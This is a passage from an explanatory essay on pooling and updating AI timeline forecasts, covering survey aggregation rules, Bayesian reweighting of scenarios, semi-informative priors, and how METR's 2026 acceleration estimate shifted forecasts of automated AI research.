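| Survey round | 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply |
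|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

With equal weights, the forecast depends on who replies. The latest round drew 2,052 replies from 19,874 invitations (10%, down from 15% in 2023), and AI Impacts analyzed 1,580 of the replies. According to Portfolio, the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues AI Impacts samples from. In 2023, people who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than others did, but they were 84% as likely as the average invitee to respond, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

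Question wording also widens the pooled distribution. AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, and the other half for the probability that it would arrive within fixed numbers of years. In 2023 the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away for respondents who named years and 34 years away for those who named probabilities. AI Impacts assigned the formats at random, so the gap can't come from different beliefs about AI. The published curve includes both groups.

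### Mean or median

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), Tom Adamczewski reanalyzed the survey's 2023 answers for AI Impacts to test how much the results depend on such choices.

Some of the gamma curves fit poorly, because a gamma curve has two parameters and can't generally pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that match all three points, and the pooled curve hardly changed.

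The pooling rule mattered much more. He couldn't use the mean of the dates, because a few people gave enormous numbers. For the automation of all occupations, the mean answer for the 50% date was about 784,000 years away, while the median was 70 years. The geometric mean of odds failed too, since many respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%. He could make it work by clipping extreme probabilities to a limit, but the limit then determined the result. With limits of about 10% and 90%, the geometric mean roughly matched the linear pool.

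The median forecast takes the middle respondent's probability at each date. Taking the median date at each probability gives the same curve. The median and mean differ even in the raw answers, before curve fitting. Among respondents who named probabilities, the mean chance that all occupations could be automated within 20 years was 12.3%, and the median was 2%. Within 50 years, the figures were 24.7% and 10%.

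In every case Adamczewski plotted, the median gave later dates than the mean at the early end and earlier dates at the late end. The table shows his preferred forecast, which uses the median and combines both milestones, beside the forecast from the older method.

| Milestone and rule | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
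| Both milestones together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The combined forecast reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than either milestone does under the mean. A linear pool of the two milestone forecasts could not do this, because each of its percentiles lies between the corresponding percentiles of its components. The median gives the earlier date because it is unaffected by how late the most skeptical respondents' forecasts are.

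The median curve ignores extreme answers, which is useful when some of them are careless but risky when opinion is split. Suppose 60 of 100 respondents hold the Slow distribution and 40 hold the Fast one. The median curve is exactly the Slow curve, with a median of 50 years, and the other 40 respondents have no effect on it. If 11 people switched from Slow to Fast, it would become exactly the Fast curve, with a median of 3 years. The same switch would move the linear pool's median from 23 years to about 9. Adamczewski found such a split in the answers about occupations. For 2080 and 2100, one large group gave probabilities near zero and another gave probabilities near one. He has very low confidence that the median is an improvement, and recommends it mainly because it gives the same answer whether one combines dates or probabilities.

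He is more confident about showing how much the respondents differ. The middle half of them gave the combined milestone a 1% to 60% chance of being reached by 2048. Earlier graphs had shaded a narrow band around the average curve, which readers could mistake for the range of opinion. The band shows only how precisely the survey measures the average, and it shrinks as more people answer, even if they disagree just as much.

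Combining the two milestones is harder to defend. Adamczewski argues that reporting them separately lets people pick the date they prefer. He found seven papers that cited either result, and six of them gave only the earlier one, for all tasks. But a combined curve hides the disagreement between the two results, which nobody has explained. A reader who needs a single curve should at least see the two separate ones beside it.

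Other surveys have also used medians. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) took the median of each parameter across the fitted curves and drew a single curve from those medians. *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a 2018 survey, pooled the fitted curves by their median. For a single broad system able to do 99% of the tasks people are paid to do, the mean of the individual 50% dates was 106 years away, while the pooled curve reached 50% in 56 years. Of the 164 people who completed that survey, 15 answered more than 5,000 years, which the researchers read as "never" and left out of the numerical analysis. In an equal linear pool, including those 15 people would have capped the curve at about 91%.

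### Pooling models and pooling people

In a review whose inputs date mostly from 2022 and earlier, Epoch AI used different rules to weight models and judgment-based forecasts. Eight staff members weighted five published models by how likely they thought each model's assumptions were to be essentially accurate. On average, they gave half the weight to Cotra's biological anchors and 28% to Davidson's semi-informative priors. They also weighted five judgment-based forecasts, including Cotra's personal forecast, the 2022 AI Impacts survey and a Metaculus forecast that combined predictions from 314 people.

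The review combined the models with a linear pool, because each model starts from different assumptions. It combined the judgments with the geometric mean of odds, on the grounds that those forecasters had already considered everything they knew. The inputs used somewhat different milestones.

| Inputs and rule | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five models, linear pool | 2032 | 2089 | 3022 |
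| Five judgments, geometric mean of odds | 2025 | 2045 | 2107 |

Epoch AI warns that the results depend on the weights, and even more on the pooling rule, especially for the models. A rough linear pool of the five judgments, calculated from the published figures, gives 24% by 2030, 57% by 2050 and 85% by 2100, while the geometric mean of odds gave 25%, 57% and 88%. The judgments were similar enough for the rule to make almost no difference.

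For the models, a linear pool of the published probabilities gives 29% by 2050, and the geometric mean of odds gives 24%. Both give 51% by 2100, so the choice of rule must matter mostly in later centuries, where some models have most of their probability. The weights matter sooner. One staff member gave the biological anchors a weight of 0.83, and another gave them 0.14. Replacing the average weights with the first person's would change the chance by 2050 to about 41%, and using the second person's would change it to about 16%.

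The distinction between models and people is sensible, but people's judgments can also rest on incompatible theories. One person may expect AI to automate its own research while another thinks a basic idea is missing. Even if each has considered everything she knows, they can't both be right, so the argument for a linear pool of models applies to them too.

### Errors that forecasters share

None of these rules can correct an error that all the forecasters share. At each date, the pooled probability lies between the lowest and highest that any forecaster gave, so if every forecast is too late, the pooled forecast is too late as well.

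Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Adding more superforecasters to a pool of superforecasters would have made the average forecast steadier without correcting its underestimate, whereas adding some company leaders would have moved it in the right direction.

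Company leaders may still be wrong about transformative AI, which none of these forecasts has yet tested, but this does suggest choosing forecasters who are likely to make different mistakes. In Epoch AI's review, for example, two of the five judgment-based forecasts drew on models from the other half of the review. Cotra derived her personal forecast from her biological anchors model, and Karnofsky drew on several of the published models. A reader who pooled all ten forecasts as if they were independent would count the biological anchors model several times.

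## Changing the weights as evidence comes in

Evidence should change the weights in a mixture as it would any other probabilities. Often the only evidence is that the milestone still hasn't arrived.

### When nothing has happened

Suppose scenario i has weight wᵢ and gave probability Fᵢ(a) to arrival within the first a years. The chance that scenario i is true and the milestone has not arrived after a years is then wᵢ(1 − Fᵢ(a)). Once the forecaster knows that nothing has arrived, she gets the new weights by dividing each of these products by their sum over all the scenarios, which is the total chance of no arrival. Truncating the whole mixture at the present changes the weights in the same way.

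The table applies this to the three-scenario example, assuming that transformative AI has not arrived by 1 January 2032.

| Component | Weight in 2027 | Chance of no arrival in five years | Product | Weight in 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.35 | 19.7% | 0.069 | 0.10 |
| Middle | 0.40 | 92.8% | 0.371 | 0.54 |
| Slow | 0.20 | 99.8% | 0.200 | 0.29 |
| Never | 0.05 | 100% | 0.050 | 0.07 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | 0.690 | 1.00 |

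The forecaster's median was January 2037 in 2027, ten years ahead, and is January 2044 in 2032, twelve years ahead. She has not changed her mind, though the seven-year shift looks like an excuse to an outsider. Her 2027 forecast already gave a 65.5% chance of arrival by January 2044, made up of 31% in the first five years and half of the remaining 69% after that. Since arrival didn't happen in the first five years, only the 69% is left, and half of it falls before January 2044, which makes that date the new median.

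The next table continues the calculation for longer waits.

| Years without arrival | Fast | Middle | Slow | Never | Median, years ahead | Chance of arrival in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 40% | 20% | 5% | 10.0 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 29% | 44% | 22% | 5% | 9.6 | 10.0% |
| 5 | 10% | 54% | 29% | 7% | 12.0 | 6.8% |
| 10 | 2% | 49% | 39% | 10% | 15.7 | 5.7% |
| 20 | 0% | 26% | 58% | 16% | 30.7 | 3.7% |

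She can publish such a table in advance so that other people can check her later forecasts against it. If she says in 2032 that her median is 20 years away, the quiet years account for only 12 of those years, and she must have learned something else or changed her mind.

The rule uses only the fact that the milestone hasn't arrived, but five real years would bring much more information. By 2032, AI might be doing half of all AI research without quite reaching the milestone, or progress might have stalled in 2028. The Fast scenario should have very different weights in these two cases.

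### Why the yearly chance falls

The chance of arrival in the next year first rises in the table because Fast's curve takes about two years to reach its peak. The later fall has a more general cause: each year without arrival makes the forecaster surer that she is in a slower scenario. Suppose an optimistic scenario gives the milestone a 20% chance every year, a pessimistic one gives it 2%, and each has a weight of one half. The chance in the first year is 11%. After five years without the milestone, the weight of the optimistic scenario has dropped to 27% and the chance for the next year to 6.8%. After 20 years that chance is 2.3%. The yearly chance within each scenario stays the same throughout, so the fall doesn't mean that the problem gets harder with time.

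In continuous time, if hᵢ is the constant rate of arrival in scenario i and h is their average at the current weights, then

dh/dt = −Σ wᵢ(hᵢ − h)².

The right-hand side is minus the variance of the rates, so h falls whenever scenarios with positive weight have different rates, and it falls faster when the variance is larger. With a single constant rate, the variance is zero and the median always stays the same distance ahead.

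Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, built a whole AGI forecast on this kind of updating. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the steps. Davidson treats each year of AI research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The simplest way to estimate such a chance is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives 1/(n + 2) after n failures. But that rule would have told the founders of the field, who met at Dartmouth College in 1956, that they had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson therefore used

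chance on the next trial = 1 / (1/p + n/v),

where p is the chance on the first trial and v, the number of "virtual successes", controls how slowly failure lowers it. With p at 1 in 100, a hundred failures bring the chance down to 1 in 200 if v is 1, but only to 1 in 110 if v is 10. He set v to 1 and chose p by looking at how long other ambitious technologies and famous mathematical conjectures had taken.

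Treating each calendar year as a trial, he got a central estimate of a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. That corresponds to a p of about 1 in 300, which the 65 failed years from 1956 to 2021 would have lowered to about 1 in 365. Defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total research done so far gave 8%, and defining it as a 1% increase in the computing power of the largest training run gave 15%. He weighted the three definitions equally, and his overall central estimate was 8%.

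In an extension, Davidson also let the continued absence of AGI change the weights on the assumptions. For example, two versions of the model might start with equal weights, one with a p of 1 in 100 and the other with 1 in 1,000. The first gives a 60% chance that AI research goes 65 years without AGI, and the second gives 94%. After those 65 years, the weights become 39% and 61%. The shift is small because a long wait was likely under both versions.

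Davidson's 8% is now of historical interest. His method deliberately ignores how close AI seems to be to the goal, which Epoch AI lists among its main weaknesses. In 2021 this probably made the near-term chances too high, since the systems of the time were so far from AGI, but five years later it makes them too low. The trial definitions have also diverged since then. If the largest training runs grew fourfold a year, five years contain about 700 compute trials and only five calendar-year trials, though each compute trial has a much smaller chance of success.

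### Evidence that favors one scenario

Other observations change the weights by the same rule. The forecaster multiplies each weight by the probability that its scenario gave to the observation, then rescales. Suppose she sees something four times as likely under Fast as under each of the other scenarios. Fast's 0.35 becomes 1.40 while the others still add up to 0.65, so Fast's new weight is 1.40/2.05, or 68%. The median drops from 10 years to about 4.3.

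| Likelihood under Fast, relative to the others | Weight of Fast | Median |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 12% | 15.6 years |
| Equal | 35% | 10.0 years |
| Twice | 52% | 6.2 years |
| Four times | 68% | 4.3 years |
| Ten times | 84% | 3.4 years |

When updating the weights, only the ratio of an observation's probabilities under the different components matters. An observation with a 40% chance under Fast and 10% under the others has the same effect as one with chances of 4% and 1%, which causes a problem discussed later in this section.

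Many observations that sound impressive have a likelihood ratio near 1. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisited her January forecast of the longest software task that AI would complete half the time at the end of 2026. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. The best model measured by January managed about five hours, and its successor, released two and a half months after it, reached about 12. If task length doubles every seven months, the successor should have reached about 6.4 hours, and if it doubles every four months, about 7.7. METR has few tasks that long, so its 95% interval for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the measurement error is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the result is only about 1.3 times as likely under the faster trend. Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally, though she concluded that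 her forecast was much too conservative.

A forecaster also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Two independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of four, have a combined ratio of 16 and would raise the weight on Fast to 90%. If the second only repeats the first, the weight should stay at 68%. News about AI progress is often repetitive, because a company's benchmark scores, its staff's opinions and journalists' accounts of both may all describe one new model.

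Sometimes evidence changes a scenario's curve rather than its weight. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project shortened its estimate of the doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). It did so after METR revised its measurements and newer models stayed on the fast trend.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) led to a much larger revision. It reported that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled since October 2025. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's 11-week investigation found that the company's internal index of benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since that date, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Staff who used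 the strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier.

Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. So a reader is partly updating on METR's judgment, and she should assign a smaller likelihood ratio than if she had seen the data.

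In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says that, based on the public version of the report, she thinks Anthropic has already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with AI plausibly the cause. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, the naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra now works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the full report.

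*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts METR's findings into a number that can be compared with the AI Futures Project's model. METR had guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so staff have to become far more than 1.7 times as productive before overall progress speeds up that much.

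In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. The authors calculated that a speedup of that size in November was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, though the project's August grading had put overall progress behind the scenario.

### Filtering and reweighting simulated runs

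A simulation model has thousands of runs instead of a handful of scenarios, but the same multiplication rule applies. Each run has its own parameters and so its own prediction for the speed-up in November 2026. The update left the parameters' distributions as they were and kept only the runs whose predictions matched METR's estimate, which is the same as multiplying a run's weight by 1 if it matched and by 0 if it didn't. The arrival dates in the remaining runs are the new forecast.

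They were mainly forecasting the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The median arrival date in the filtered runs is February 2027. The post compares this date with several simpler calculations.

| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
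|---|---|
| Model runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extrapolating AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating AI's effect on software research per benchmark point | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's tasks that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extrapolating the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |

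The filtered runs give an earlier date than the straight-line extrapolation because they allow for further automation, and because in most of them AI already had more research taste (the ability to choose good experiments) in September 2026. In the median run, AI's taste matched that of a median human researcher. This result follows from the model's assumption about what a 1.7-fold speed-up requires and was not a condition of the filter, so tests of AI's research taste could show whether the filter picked out the right runs.

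Keeping only runs that matched the November figure and also had a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 moved the forecast later. In these runs, AI's contribution (the speed-up minus 1) grew from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, doubling about every 3.3 months. In runs that matched only the November figure, it had typically grown faster than that, and it continued to grow faster afterwards.

Keeping only runs close to 1.7 treats METR's estimate as correct, but METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Another method is to keep every run and multiply its weight by the chance that METR would have arrived at its estimate if that run were true. The table compares the two methods using invented shares of runs. It treats METR's range as a 90% interval, which gives a standard error of about 0.25 in the natural logarithm of the acceleration.

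| Speed-up due to AI in the run | Share of runs before | After a strict filter | After weighting for error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| 1.3 | 36% | 0% | 46% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 0% | 20% |
| 1.7 | 4% | 100% | 9% |

The last two columns differ greatly. If the forecaster trusts her original runs, she should mostly conclude from a surprising estimate with a wide margin of error that the true figure is somewhat higher than she expected and the estimate is somewhat too high. The strict filter is closer to the truth if METR's estimate is accurate or if the August model never deserved much trust.

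Forecasters can also reweight runs to match a judgment instead of an observation. Halstead did this in August to lower his probability that the Automated Coder arrives by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. In a rough version with three periods, runs where it arrives before 2030 would count 60/70, or 0.86 times as much as before, runs where it arrives between 2030 and 2035 would keep their weight, and later runs would count double. Each run keeps its own gap between the Automated Coder and TED-AI, so if the late runs also tend to have long gaps, the forecast gap lengthens too.

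### When every component is surprised

Rescaling always produces weights that sum to 1, even if every scenario predicted the evidence badly. If an observation had a 4% chance under Fast and a 1% chance under the others, Fast's weight rises to 68%, just as it would if those chances were 40% and 10%. But with the lower chances, the forecaster should also suspect that none of her scenarios is right.

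One protection is to set aside some weight beforehand for the possibility that the model is wrong. Suppose that this remainder has a weight of 5% and gives the observation a 30% chance, while the model as a whole gives it 3%. After the observation, the remainder has

0.05 × 0.30 / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.03) = 34%.

More than a third of her forecast now depends on the remainder, about which she can say almost nothing, so changing the weights is no longer enough. She needs to work out what the remainder contains and give it a curve. A scenario invented in November can be made to predict a 1.7-fold speed-up perfectly, so the fit alone is no evidence for it. She has to start from the weight she would have given the new scenario in August and apply the evidence to that.

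Lifland and colleagues considered whether different parameter values or a different structure could explain the miss by the AI Futures Project's model, but came to no strong conclusions. They published quickly because they thought the subject urgent, and they warn that the model may contain errors, though they think these are very unlikely to undermine their main conclusions. Their final forecasts don't simply copy the filtered model's output. Assuming nobody deliberately slows AI development much, they all think the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

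In August, Lifland moved his forecast later in case the model contained errors, but the next big surprise pointed toward earlier dates. Unless forecasters know which direction their errors usually take, doubt about a model is a reason to add a wide component to the mixture, with probability on both early and late dates.

Other people start from different weights or read the evidence differently. Zvi Mowshowitz still puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at a little under 50%. He thinks many people who revised their forecasts in November should have done so months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about themselves. METR's report was less surprising to people who had already taken those statements into account, and it should change their weights less.

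The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. Naam, whose figures for real tasks at OpenAI and Google suggest much slower progress than benchmarks do, points to an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano. They find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, but leave open how much of it came from AI. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but companies also spend money on staff, data and experiments. If those inputs caused most of the acceleration, the Middle scenario predicts it almost as well as Fast does, and the ratio between them is close to 1.

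### What resolved forecasts can show

When a question resolves, each forecaster's weight in a pool should be multiplied by the probability she gave to what happened, and the weights then rescaled to sum to 100%. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems by December 2027, and in September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of them. If another forecaster had given 28%, equal weights on the two would have become 20% for Todd and 80% for the other. The rule can't be applied to a forecaster who only called the outcome "likely", because she gave no probability.

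Todd's October 2026 comparison covers other questions on which AI beat the forecasts.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
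| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

These four misses are not independent evidence. Todd attributes his own mostly to one uncertainty. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue or fall back to the old rate, and he often forecast a point halfway between. AI stayed on the faster trend. Forecasting the halfway point is the same mistake as averaging dates, because neither trend predicts that result. If he had put half the weight on each trend, his forecast would have had two peaks, and the results would have shifted most of the weight to the faster trend.

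The comparison is better evidence about that choice than about when transformative AI will arrive. A resolved question changes the relative weights of two scenarios only if its answer was more likely under one than the other. Someone who thinks AI lacks an essential ability, such as learning on the job, may still have expected high scores in mathematics. The forecasters who predicted little effect on GDP and employment by now were right, but nearly every scenario implied the same.

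The company leaders' good record is also weaker evidence than it looks. Over the 18 months that Todd examined, what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. Someone who always forecasts rapid progress will do well in any fast period. Only a slow period would distinguish that person from a good forecaster, and these 18 months didn't include one.

The way someone grades a forecast can matter as much as the outcomes. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on their scenario's quantitative predictions was about 65% as fast as they had described. That figure is an average over categories of prediction, while the average over individual predictions was 75% and the median was 84%. At 65% of the original pace, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, before allowing for slower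 growth in computing power and staff.

The forecasts for 2027 will resolve soon, but they will not do much to separate forecasters whose probabilities are fairly close. Suppose one forecaster gives the Superhuman AI Researcher a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 and another gives it 45%. If it arrives, the first forecaster's weight relative to the second's rises by a factor of 60/45, or 1.33. If it doesn't, the second's weight relative to the first's rises by a factor of 55/40, or 1.38. Either way, a reader who began with equal weights would end up with about 57% or 58% on the forecaster who did better.
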